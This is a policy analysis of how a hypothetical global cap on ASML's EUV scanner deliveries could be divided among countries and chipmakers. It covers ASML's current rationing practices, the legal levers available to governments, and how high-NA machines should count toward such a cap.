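# Dividing a capped supply of EUV scanners among countries and chipmakers

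## EUV scanners, their buyers and what a cap would change

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints the finest patterns of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes every EUV scanner and sells them mainly to five chipmakers. Those five make most of the advanced processors and memory chips that large AI systems run on, so the number of scanners they can get strongly affects how fast the world's supply of AI computing power can grow.

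Some researchers want governments to be able to slow that growth. One way would be an agreed cap on the number of EUV scanners that ASML may deliver worldwide in a year. No such cap exists. If states agreed on one, they would immediately have to decide who gets the machines. That decision would shift billions of dollars among Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe, and affect some of their national industrial plans.

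### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a round silicon wafer. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects a pattern onto the film. Chemical steps then turn the pattern into wires or parts of transistors. An exposure is one pass of a wafer through a scanner to print one layer, and an advanced chip needs dozens. Only the finest layers need EUV, and older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the rest.

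The case for EUV comes down to wavelength. The smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (the optics' light-gathering angle) and k is a process factor that engineers struggle to push much below 0.3. The best DUV scanners use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is about 143 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and in a standard EUV scanner λ/NA is about 41. A fab can reach finer features with DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, but each extra pass costs time and adds errors.

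Making the light is the hard part of building an EUV scanner. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses as in older scanners.

ASML sells two generations of EUV scanner. The standard one, low-NA, has a numerical aperture of 0.33. The newer one, high-NA, has 0.55, which brings λ/NA down to about 25 nanometres. Low-NA scanners do most EUV production, and the current model handles 230 wafers an hour against 160 for the one before, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. High-NA is only now entering production. By the end of 2025 customers had run a little over 400,000 wafers on all high-NA machines combined, about as many as a single current low-NA scanner would process in ten weeks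 running non-stop at its rated speed. In July 2026 Intel became the first to ship a high-volume processor with some layers printed by high-NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

### Who buys them

AI hardware needs logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips, which hold the data. AI processors use a stacked, very fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Advanced logic and memory chips are both made with EUV, so a cap would affect both. Memory makers adopted EUV later than logic makers, and ASML reports that their use of it rose in 2025 as the cost of each exposure fell. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the five buyers that heise's *Lithography systems* lists, use EUV only for memory, so a rule written with only logic chips in mind would overlook them.

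| Buyer | Home | What it makes with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Logic chips to other firms' designs, including Nvidia's and Apple's |
| Samsung | South Korea | Memory, and logic for itself and for others |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Memory |
| Micron | United States | Memory |
| Intel | United States | Logic, mostly its own processors |

The five large buyers of EUV scanners are far from equally important. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic used in AI chips, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), discussed below. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only companies that make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Elon Musk's proposed TeraFab may become a sixth large buyer. It has yet to produce a chip but could order a great many scanners.

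### How many there are to divide

ASML booked sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, up from 44 the year before. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, 44 of the 48 were low-NA and four were high-NA. The company's expansion targets cover only low-NA scanners.

Those targets have kept rising. In April 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, spoke of shipping 60 low-NA scanners in 2026 and having capacity for 80 in 2027. Daily Sabah's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast on growing AI chip demand* (2026) described the 60 as 25 percent more than in 2025. That appears to be a comparison with all 48 machines; compared with the 44 low-NA machines, the increase is 36 percent. In July ASML (2026) put low-NA capacity for 2026 at around 65. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and was "investigating" another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110.

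By October, ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more scanners on top of the 110, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, conceded that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Reuters puts the price of one machine at about $200 million, so 110 a year would cost about $22 billion.

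Physical limits on production already restrict how many EUV scanners ASML's customers can buy, and ASML already decides in some fashion who waits. The effect of a cap would depend on the year. A ceiling of 80 scanners a year would have changed nothing in 2025, when ASML sold 48, but in 2028 it would block the sale of more than a quarter of the scanners ASML hopes to be able to build.

### Why one supplier makes a cap conceivable

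EUV scanners should be easier for governments to ration than a product made by many firms in many places, because they have one seller with one home government, and few enough are made each year to list individually. AI chips, by comparison, number in the millions, and each is small enough to carry in a suitcase. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues more generally that controlling new chip production is tractable because so few facilities and suppliers are involved, and that it is considerably easier than finding chips that firms have already sold.

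States already decide where EUV scanners may go. ASML has sold none to China since 2019, which Fortune (2024) attributes to US rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits US and allied export controls with holding Huawei's chip output to a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. This precedent shows that governments can block EUV deliveries to one country, but they have never had to divide a fixed number of machines among friendly buyers who all have a claim.

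The single-supplier argument is weak in two places, both involving China. Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC are buying older DUV machines and adapting them to make advanced chips, the American Enterprise Institute reports. A cap on EUV scanners would therefore not limit the production of every AI chip. China also reportedly has a prototype EUV machine, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, takes as a sign that the country will pursue its own equipment whatever the West does. A prototype is still far from a machine that prints 230 wafers an hour, day after day. But if China builds such a machine, a cap on ASML's deliveries would bind everyone except China, unless China had joined the agreement and agreed to have its own machines counted. Ansari (2026) argues more generally, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls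 practical is getting shorter.

### What others have proposed

The most detailed plan for controlling chip production is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest AI training runs and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. Article VI would let AI chip production continue by default, while a technical body tracked each new chip from the making of its memory and logic, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared facility. If such tracking was not feasible or not in place, AI chip production would stop until the body was satisfied.

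The article's rules are stricter for machines than for chips. Member states may trade AI chips among themselves with a presumption of approval. Transfers of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption, and each one needs the consensus of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which must weigh the risk that the recipient diverts the equipment or later withdraws from the treaty. Scher and colleagues also give the council an optional power to limit the total number of AI chips made in a year, with room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion".

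This comes close to controlling EUV deliveries, but only case by case. Article VI sets no yearly number of machines and no rule for choosing between two acceptable buyers who want the same one. In practice, each of the two council members would hold a veto over every scanner, and a chipmaker could not know in January how many it would have by December. Another paragraph lets equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips move freely between members, but the same EUV scanner can print phone processors one week and AI processors the next. The draft leaves the exact definitions to an annex. A cap on deliveries avoids the need to classify scanners by the chips they print, because it counts every machine.

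The idea of halting fabs that nobody can track has since appeared in research on verification, the study of how states could check one another's compliance. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposed agreements by purpose: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding hidden ones. For new chips, they combine tracking from the fab onwards with a presumption against transfers outside the system, and they adopt Scher and colleagues' rule that an untrackable fab must stop. They judge that this would suffice today, and that in the worst case states could halt all new chip production, since there are only a handful of fabs and suppliers.

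Their inventory has a row for export controls on fab equipment and another for caps on chip production, and only two of the eight proposals include either measure. It has no row for dividing equipment deliveries.

Other proposals would restrict scanners or chips but don't say how to divide a capped supply of scanners. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting access to EUV machines, inspecting fabs to enforce a limit on the number of chips they make, and shutting fabs down under satellite observation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would put both generations of EUV scanner on an international register, but its suggested quotas, which countries or blocs would set for their own manufacturers, apply to finished AI chips. In a Dutch newspaper, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten (a co-author of *How to Catch a GPU*) argued for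 selling ASML's most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that their main target was TeraFab. Their test would determine who may buy scanners, but not how many each of the five current buyers should get if they all passed.

As of December 2026, no published scheme seems to exist for dividing a capped number of EUV deliveries among countries or firms. Anyone designing one has to borrow from ASML's own practice and from how governments have divided other scarce things.

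### What a cap would and would not slow

Under the draft treaty, a large fab that makes AI processors could double its output if inspectors could track every AI chip leaving it and the council had approved the equipment and set no production limit. If inspectors could not track the chips, the fab's AI output would fall to zero. Under a delivery cap, the fab could keep running as before, inspected or not, and only the number of new scanners it could add next year would change. A cap is therefore much less targeted, because it does not regulate how anyone uses the chips. But it also requires much less monitoring, since someone only has to count the machines leaving ASML and check where they arrive.

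A cap would also work slowly, because it limits new deliveries and leaves every existing scanner running. If states had held low-NA deliveries at 65 a year from 2026 to 2028, ASML would have delivered 195 machines over the three years instead of the 260 or so its plans imply. The world's printing capacity would still have grown every year, but by less.

Chipmakers can also get more output from the scanners they already have. ASML upgraded a significant number at customers' sites in 2025, and further upgrades are part of its response to the current shortage. Going from 160 to 230 wafers an hour raises a scanner's output by 44 percent, and a cap on deliveries alone would not limit that gain. Installed scanners also depend on service. A manufacturing expert cited by CNAS, writing about the DUV machines in China, says ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months. If the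 same is true of EUV, installed scanners will keep running only as long as ASML services them. Governments could then reduce the number of working scanners by stopping that service, though this would be a far harsher measure than a cap on deliveries.

The number of scanners also does not fix the number of AI chips. Fabs use the same equipment to make chips for phones and laptops, and when scanners are scarce, a chipmaker has a strong incentive to use them for its most profitable products, which are currently AI chips. Part of the burden of a cap would then fall on buyers of ordinary electronics, and AI computing power would grow faster than one would predict from the scanner count alone. Better algorithms are also reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year according to estimates cited by Barnett.

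## How ASML divides scarce scanners now

In April 2026 Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July ASML still thought it could keep up. Dassen called 85 low-NA scanners for 2027 a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could build, according to Statementdog's earnings-call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But customers kept raising their forecasts, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). By October Fouquet no longer expected to meet those forecasts in full.

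By July, orders covered nearly all of the low-NA scanners planned for 2027, and ASML had taken many orders for 2028. Some customers have since asked to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML does not disclose each customer's place in the queue, and Dassen declined to tell analysts how much of the 2028 supply was already sold. Most of what outsiders know about the rationing comes from remarks to investors.

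### Deposits

KSL reports that ASML now demands large down payments, which Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer later tries to cancel. When machines are scarce and a place in the queue is free, a chipmaker has good reason to order more than it expects to need and cancel the surplus later. The supplier then cannot tell which orders reflect real demand.

A little arithmetic shows how a deposit changes this. Suppose a chipmaker thinks there is a probability p that it will need one more scanner. Having the machine when needed is worth V to the firm, and cancelling the order costs it the deposit, D. The extra order pays if

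p × V > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (V + D)

With no deposit, ordering makes sense at any probability above zero. If V is $100 million and D is $25 million, the chipmaker should order only if the probability is above 20 percent. At a deposit of $50 million the threshold is 33 percent. (The figures are invented.)

ASML needs this information because it has to commit to output long before delivery. In 2025 it had its optics supplier, Zeiss, prepare for far fewer immersion scanners (the most advanced DUV machines) than customers turned out to want, so output of those machines was low in the first half of 2026. ASML is taking the opposite risk with EUV. In July it was preparing for 110 low-NA scanners in 2028 without orders for that many.

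Deposits also favour buyers with a lot of cash. At $50 million each, deposits on ten scanners would total $500 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $60–64 billion that TSMC plans to invest in 2026, but it would be a heavy burden for a firm that has yet to sell a chip. Many established chipmakers can also count on income from the long-term agreements they are signing with customers.

### Holding back orders for 2029 and 2030

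ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Dassen explained that it did not want to take orders from customers A, B and C and then tell customer D "sorry, we're sold out". Under a first-come, first-served rule, the chipmakers with the firmest plans and the most money could buy up several years of output before anyone else had decided what to build.

The freeze protects customer D's chance to order, but when the order book opens, ASML will still have to decide how many machines each customer gets. The freeze also came too late for 2027, which was nearly fully booked by July. Even so, a newcomer can apparently still get a machine. TeraFab will receive its first EUV scanner in mid-2027, according to an October headline in Bits&Chips.

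ASML has its own reasons to wait before accepting orders. It is still working out how much it can build, and the first phase of its new Eindhoven site will not open until 2029. Waiting probably also helps it raise prices, because it can still set the price of an order it has not accepted. Dassen did not give that as a reason, but he told analysts in July that long order lead times delay the effect of any price increase.

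The freeze disadvantages chipmakers that plan early. A leading-edge fab takes years to build, and a company breaking ground in 2027 would like to know that it will have scanners in 2029.

### Checking whether the fab will be ready

ASML says it is also using the pause to assess whether customers will be ready for the machines. A fab can't use an EUV scanner until it has a finished clean room (the dust-free hall where it makes chips), enough power and trained staff. If one chipmaker's clean room is ready in March and another's in November, sending the scanner to the first gains eight months of production. A scanner running non-stop at 230 wafers an hour would make about 1.3 million exposures in that time.

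ASML is well placed to make this judgement. In July Dassen said the company was talking to all its customers and knew their building plans, including TeraFab's, as Sterling reported for Reuters. ASML's own engineers install and service the machines, so a chipmaker would struggle to hide a construction delay for long.

Upgrades give some relief to customers waiting for scanners, and Fouquet said in July that they were asking ASML to release new upgrades sooner. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. But upgrades don't help a newcomer, which has no scanners to upgrade.

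### Raising the price

ASML sets prices by what a machine is worth to the customer. Dassen said in July that this used to mean the price of a new model rose with the number of wafers it could process. Customers got other improvements free, such as sharper imaging and better overlay (how accurately each layer lines up with the one below). Scarcity has given ASML more bargaining power, and it is now negotiating for a larger share of the value its machines create. It has said it will benefit from price increases in 2027 and 2028.

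The increases have reportedly angered TSMC, ASML's largest customer. TSMC had already complained about the price of high-NA machines, as an analyst reminded ASML on the July call. Dassen said the timing of any increase would depend on each customer's orders.

Higher prices have not ended the queue. ASML expects to charge more in 2027 and 2028 and still leave some demand unmet, so it is selling scanners for less than some buyers would pay. Raising prices until the queue disappeared would be close to holding an auction. ASML has good reason not to charge the most it can in a shortage, because it has only a few large customers and hopes to supply them all for decades. Dassen spoke of sharing the value with customers in "an equitable way".

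For now, ASML and the chipmakers that get machines share the benefit of scarcity. A cap would increase that benefit. If ASML could still set prices, it could collect much of the scarcity rent (the extra value a scanner gains from the cap), even though governments had created the scarcity.

### What European competition law allows

EU competition law limits how ASML can treat its customers. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by giving equivalent customers different terms that put some at a competitive disadvantage. As the only maker of EUV scanners, ASML would struggle to argue that it is not dominant.

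The closest precedent is from the 1973–74 oil crisis, when BP cut deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyers' cooperative, much more sharply than to its regular customers. The European Commission found in 1977 that BP had abused a dominant position. The Court of Justice annulled the decision the following year because ABG was only an occasional customer by the time of the crisis, and BP was entitled to put its regular customers first.

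The judgment would give ASML some legal support for favouring TSMC or Samsung over a company that had never bought a scanner. It would help much less if ASML favoured one regular customer over another in the same position. The case also concerned a short emergency, and a court might be less tolerant if ASML favoured existing customers for years, as could happen under a cap.

### Did investing in ASML buy priority?

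In 2012 ASML asked its biggest customers to help pay to develop EUV and a separate technology for larger wafers. Three agreed, and together they bought 23 percent of the company.

| Investor | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

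The shares carried no vote except in special circumstances. ASML said the research results would be available to every chipmaker without restriction, so the investors did not buy exclusive access to EUV. Intel placed advance orders for development and production machines alongside its investment, and those orders gave it a claim to particular machines, as any order would.

Later events don't suggest that owning ASML shares gave chipmakers lasting priority for scanners. Intel invested the most, but it had EUV in production only in 2023, while Samsung and TSMC had it by 2019. This is weak evidence about priority, because Intel had chosen to do without EUV for longer. TSMC's case is stronger evidence, because it sold its stake in 2015 and is still ASML's largest customer.

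Intel received high-NA scanners first, and ASML said this was why Intel led in production. Intel had ordered the machines early, when other chipmakers were hesitating. An early order seems to have mattered more than a shareholding in ASML, at least for a product that few others wanted yet.

### When governments can move a buyer up the queue

Governments have powers of their own to put one customer's order ahead of another's. None of the main ones fits EUV scanners well.

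The European Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission issue priority-rated orders, which a company must fill before its other contracts. EU member states, acting through the Council, must first declare a semiconductor crisis. The Commission can then give these orders to fabs with a special status under the Act, and to other companies in the chip supply chain that agreed to accept them in return for public money. The orders cover semiconductors, intermediate products and raw materials, and must serve critical sectors such as health, energy and defence.

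On an ordinary reading, this power does not cover chipmaking equipment. A scanner is neither a chip nor a raw material, and it is hard to call it an intermediate product because no part of it ends up in a chip. The Commission could use the power to tell a subsidised fab to make chips for hospital equipment first, but not to tell ASML to send that fab a scanner.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised law, the Chips Act 2.0. To cover scanners, the final text would have to list manufacturing equipment among the products it covers and bind equipment makers whether or not they had taken subsidies. Stronger powers over fabs alone would not change ASML's queue. The 2023 rules continue to apply until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new text.

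The US Defense Production Act covers a much wider range of goods, including manufacturing equipment. Under its rating system, a supplier must schedule an order rated "DO" ahead of unrated orders, and one rated "DX" ahead of both. The order has to serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A chipmaker with a rated order for military chips must ask for separate authority to use that rating when ordering the machines to make them.

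A larger obstacle is that ASML assembles its EUV scanners in Veldhoven, and American ratings do not bind a Dutch factory. Under a non-binding arrangement, the United States and the Netherlands each ask their companies to give priority to the other's defence orders. The US government also has some indirect leverage, since ASML makes EUV light sources in San Diego and other modules in Connecticut, and the government could put those parts under rated orders. That would be a clumsy way to help Intel or Micron, because holding up parts can stop ASML from finishing a machine but does not determine which customer gets it.

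The Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate goods directly, which is closer to what a cap would require. Presidents have seldom used this power. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep certain masks and gloves in the United States. That restricted goods already in the country, and dividing a foreign company's future output would be far more ambitious.

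The Dutch government has the most direct authority over ASML. In September 2025 it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law, to gain control over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. It suspended the order in November. This showed that the government will intervene in a chip company when it fears for supply. But the act is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, so it seems a poor basis for dividing scanners among foreign buyers every year. A lasting cap would probably need new Dutch or European legislation, even if every government involved agreed on the shares.

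### Should governments direct supply at all?

Fouquet objected to directed supply in June 2026, and ASML's practice suggests a reasonable case against it. Moving one chipmaker up the queue moves another down, and the second may have planned a fab around its delivery date. An official in Brussels or Washington would also know less than ASML about which clean rooms are on schedule. And if chipmakers thought lobbying could override a signed order, they would lobby more and trust their delivery dates less.

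These are good arguments against frequent intervention in individual orders, but weaker ones against a published rule that sets shares in advance. Such a rule could still let ASML schedule deliveries within each share and temporarily reassign a machine if a fab was late.

The case for directing where scanners go is that ASML has no duty to pursue public aims. In July, Fouquet described the company's first mission as providing customers with what they need. That is a sensible aim for a supplier, but it doesn't help decide whether a scanner should go to Taiwan or Arizona, or whether memory for AI matters more than chips for cars and hospitals. Governments already spend heavily on subsidies to influence those choices.

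A cap would strengthen the case for governments to direct who gets scanners. ASML can currently respond to a shortage by building more machines, and it is moving prototypes and research machines out of its production halls to do so. A binding cap would rule out that response. Governments would have caused the shortage, so they could hardly leave a private company to decide who got fewer scanners.

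### ASML's practice as an allocation rule

It would be hard to get scanners into use faster than ASML does. Deposits discourage speculative orders, and readiness checks keep expensive machines from standing idle. ASML can also adjust its plans every quarter as forecasts change, without reopening an international agreement. A cap designed without ASML's knowledge of orders, readiness and forecasts would waste some of the few scanners it allowed.

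ASML's current process is a much weaker way of deciding who deserves a scanner. ASML publishes no criteria for choosing between two customers who are both ready and able to pay. An unsuccessful customer can complain or go to court, but it has no published share to cite. ASML also profits from its decisions, through prices now and customer relations later. Buyers may tolerate this when they all expect more machines next year. A government that had agreed to limit its own chip industry would have less reason to, especially if it suspected that a rival's companies were getting better treatment.

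The arrangement also depends on supply continuing to grow. In a hypothetical case, chipmakers want 100 scanners in the first year, 110 in the second and 120 in the third. If ASML delivers 85, 110 and 122, it ends the third year with 13 unfilled orders, and a customer at the back of the queue waits a few months. The first two figures are close to what ASML currently hopes to deliver in 2027 and 2028. If a cap instead holds deliveries at 80 a year, the backlog grows from 20 to 50 and then to 90, more than a full year's supply.

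In that situation a deposit would do less to filter out false demand, because nearly all the orders would be real. It would mostly favour the chipmakers that could afford to leave money with ASML for longest. Holding back orders would stop working too, since customer D would face the same shortage whenever the order book opened, and someone would have to decide how many scanners D should get.

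## Choosing what the cap counts

Two chipmakers could each receive ten EUV scanners under a cap and end up with very different printing capacity, because models vary. An older low-NA model prints 160 wafers an hour, and the current one prints up to 230. A high-NA scanner costs about twice as much as a low-NA one, and on some layers a single pass through it replaces three low-NA passes. The choice of unit therefore helps some buyers and hurts others even before shares are set. If every scanner counts as one, the cap favours whoever buys the most capable models.

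### Machines, speeds or exposures

Counting machines is the simplest method, and a scanner is hard to hide. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that ASML takes each scanner apart, flies it to the customer on many planes and spends months reassembling it.

But scanners keep getting faster. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a low-NA model planned for 2027–28 that prints at least 260 wafers an hour, and one for 2030–31 that prints at least 300. At their rated speed, 60 current scanners can print 13,800 wafers an hour. Sixty of the 2030–31 model could print 18,000, so the same cap would allow 30 percent more wafers without any decision to raise it. ASML would also have more reason to build faster machines, since it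 could no longer grow by selling more of them.

Capping the number of machines also makes expensive models more attractive. Suppose the cap makes the right to buy any scanner worth $100 million. A $200 million low-NA scanner then effectively costs $300 million, and a $400 million high-NA scanner costs $500 million. The high-NA scanner therefore costs 1.7 times as much as the low-NA one, instead of twice as much. Adding the same fixed charge to a cheap and an expensive version of a product shifts demand towards the expensive one, which economists call the Alchian–Allen effect.

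Counting rated wafers per hour would account for the faster low-NA models. A scanner that prints 300 wafers an hour would use up 1.3 times as much of the cap as one that prints 230. But it would make the high-NA problem worse, because high-NA scanners print fewer wafers an hour. Each would count for less than a low-NA scanner despite costing twice as much.

Speed ratings also depend on test conditions. ASML's product page for its current low-NA model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, gives the scanner's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. The page for the high-NA model, *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, uses a dose of 50, which takes longer to deliver. If exposure time were the only limit, a scanner that prints 230 wafers an hour at the lower dose would print 138 at the higher one. Moving the wafer also takes time, so the true figure should be between 138 and 230. An agreement that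 counted speed would need one standard test, preferably run by someone other than ASML.

Exposures per year would come closest to what the cap is meant to limit, since every advanced chip needs a certain number of them. But nobody knows at delivery how many exposures a scanner will make, because that depends on the dose the fab uses, how often the machine breaks down and whether there are always wafers waiting for it. States could count exposures afterwards from machine logs, but then they would have to monitor how every fab runs, and the main attraction of a delivery cap is that it avoids this. If they used forecasts instead, chipmakers would have a reason to forecast low, and a firm that ran its scanners badly would qualify for more of them.

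A sensible compromise is to count machines but weight them by model. A current low-NA scanner, rated at 230 wafers an hour, counts as one unit. Later low-NA models count as more units in proportion to their speed in the same test. High-NA scanners need a separate weight, because speed alone doesn't measure most of what they do.

### How many scanners a gigawatt of AI chips takes

Exposures are still useful for estimating what a cap would do to AI. Patel worked out how many scanners it takes to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips, the generation that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. The chips take about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic (3-nanometre), each with 20 EUV exposures, which comes to 1.1 million exposures. Another 6,000 wafers of slightly older logic and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.

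Patel assumed that a scanner prints 75 wafers an hour and is working 90 percent of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners

Patel called this three and a half scanners and put their cost at $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt of capacity. (That implies over $300 million per scanner, well above the $200 million Reuters gives.) Because such a large investment depends on a few scanners, buyers under a cap would probably be willing to pay far more than the list price.

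By this estimate, memory would account for nearly 800,000 of the 2 million exposures, even if the older logic wafers needed 20 each. A cap that covered only scanners for logic would therefore miss about 40 percent of the EUV work behind an AI data centre.

The weakest assumption is the scanner's speed. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is a third of the current model's rating, and he said he was ignoring throughput improvements for simplicity. Scanners probably do run somewhat slower than their rating, because fabs may use higher doses than it assumes and scanners sometimes wait for wafers. But if a fab could run the current model at its full 230 wafers an hour for 90 percent of the year, 1.1 scanners would be enough for a gigawatt. At 160 wafers an hour, it would take 1.6. The estimate of scanners per gigawatt could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

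The calculation also assumes that the scanners print only AI chips, and it holds for only one generation of those chips. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, so a gigawatt of later chips would probably do more computing. The same 3.5 scanners can make another gigawatt's worth of chips each following year. Patel expected the world to have about 700 EUV scanners by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else.

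### What a high-NA scanner should count for

A high-NA scanner could reasonably count for anything from about half a unit to three units, depending on the measure.

Measured by speed, a high-NA scanner counts as less than one unit. A scanner prints a wafer in dozens of separate shots, and a high-NA scanner covers only half the usual area in each. Small chips fit within that area, but the scanner has to print the largest AI processors, at about 800 square millimetres, in two halves and join them, which chipmakers call stitching. Tom's Hardware lists the current high-NA model at 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. Dividing these rates by 230 gives 0.76 and 0.59 units.

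A high-NA scanner costs about as much as two low-NA ones. Advanced low-NA scanners start at about €170 million and high-NA ones reportedly cost more than €350 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. Price is a useful check because it gives some idea of what buyers think the machine can do. It would make a poor formula, though, because ASML could change how much of the cap each machine used by changing its prices.

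The most relevant measure is how much low-NA work a high-NA scanner replaces. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, describe results that Intel and IBM presented at an industry conference. For one layer of metal wiring, Intel replaced three low-NA exposures and more than 40 process steps with a single high-NA exposure. IBM looked at layers where one high-NA exposure would replace three or four low-NA exposures. For the layer of tiny holes that connect the wiring, Patel and Koch assume it would replace two.

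The value in scanner units is then

exposures replaced × (high-NA wafers per hour / 230)

| Low-NA exposures replaced by one high-NA exposure | Small chips, no stitching | Large AI processors, with stitching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Testing both machines at the same dose could raise these values by up to two-thirds. Downtime lowers them slightly. High-NA scanners were available 84 percent of the time in July 2026, and ASML's target for the end of the year was 90 percent (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

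The table also applies only to layers where one high-NA exposure replaces several low-NA ones. Intel uses high-NA only for the finest layers, according to HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography*. IBM found that a high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a low-NA one, so a chipmaker saves money only if each high-NA exposure replaces at least three. If a cap made low-NA scanners scarce enough, though, a chipmaker might use high-NA for a layer that needs only two low-NA exposures, to free up low-NA scanners. Intel can already print some layers of its 18A chips on either type of scanner, and an Intel executive quoted by ASML credits this with increasing output.

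Two units seems a fair rate for now. It matches the price ratio, falls between the two values for layers that would otherwise need three low-NA exposures, and is easy to apply. But it is a judgement, so a technical body should review it every few years using production data.

### Who gains if it counts as one

Suppose two chipmakers each have a share of 12 units. One buys 12 low-NA scanners. The other wants six high-NA scanners and will use the rest of its share for low-NA ones. If a high-NA scanner counts as one unit, the second chipmaker gets six of each. Assuming a high-NA scanner does the work of two low-NA ones, its 12 machines do the work of 18 low-NA scanners, and it has 60 percent of the new capacity instead of half.

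If each high-NA scanner counts as two, the second chipmaker gets only the six high-NA machines, and the cap treats the two firms as equal. But if each of those machines does the work of only 1.2 low-NA scanners, as the lowest figure in the table suggests, the second firm ends up with 37.5 percent of their combined capacity. Too high a rate would penalise a chipmaker for trying the new technology early.

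Intel now has the most to gain from a low rate. It had two of the first five high-NA scanners, while TSMC, Samsung and a laboratory run by ASML and the Belgian research institute imec had one each, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). Memory makers have the next most to gain. SK Hynix wants to use high-NA in mass production from 2028, according to a report carried by Euronext, and Samsung is aiming for the same year. TSMC has the world's largest fleet of low-NA scanners and would prefer a high rate for now, but it plans to use high-NA in volume production from 2030, when a high rate would start to disadvantage it too.

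The rate may be easier to agree on early, because a chipmaker that will be on both sides of the argument within five years has some reason to accept a fair formula.

The rate at which high-NA scanners count toward the cap matters little this year but could matter a lot by 2028. ASML sells only a handful of them a year, but in early 2024 it told Reuters that it planned to deliver 20 a year by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Under a cap of 60 units, 20 high-NA scanners would leave room for 40 low-NA ones if each high-NA scanner counted as one unit, and for 20 if each counted as two. At $400 million per high-NA scanner and $200 million per low-NA one, ASML's sales would be $16 billion in the first case and $12 billion in the second. ASML would therefore have a strong interest in the lower rate, and states should be careful about relying on its advice.

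The rate used for new scanners also has to apply to those already bought. If shares depend on the installed base, counting high-NA scanners as two gives their owners a larger share. With separate rates, a country could ask for its existing high-NA scanners to count as two and its new ones as one.

### The plan for larger masks

In September 2026 ASML and its main customers backed a move to larger masks, which would make high-NA scanners more productive. Masks, the stencils that each hold the pattern for one layer of a chip, have been six inches square for decades, and the plan is to double their length to 12 inches. A high-NA scanner could then print a chip as large as today's biggest AI processors in one exposure, instead of stitching separate exposures together.

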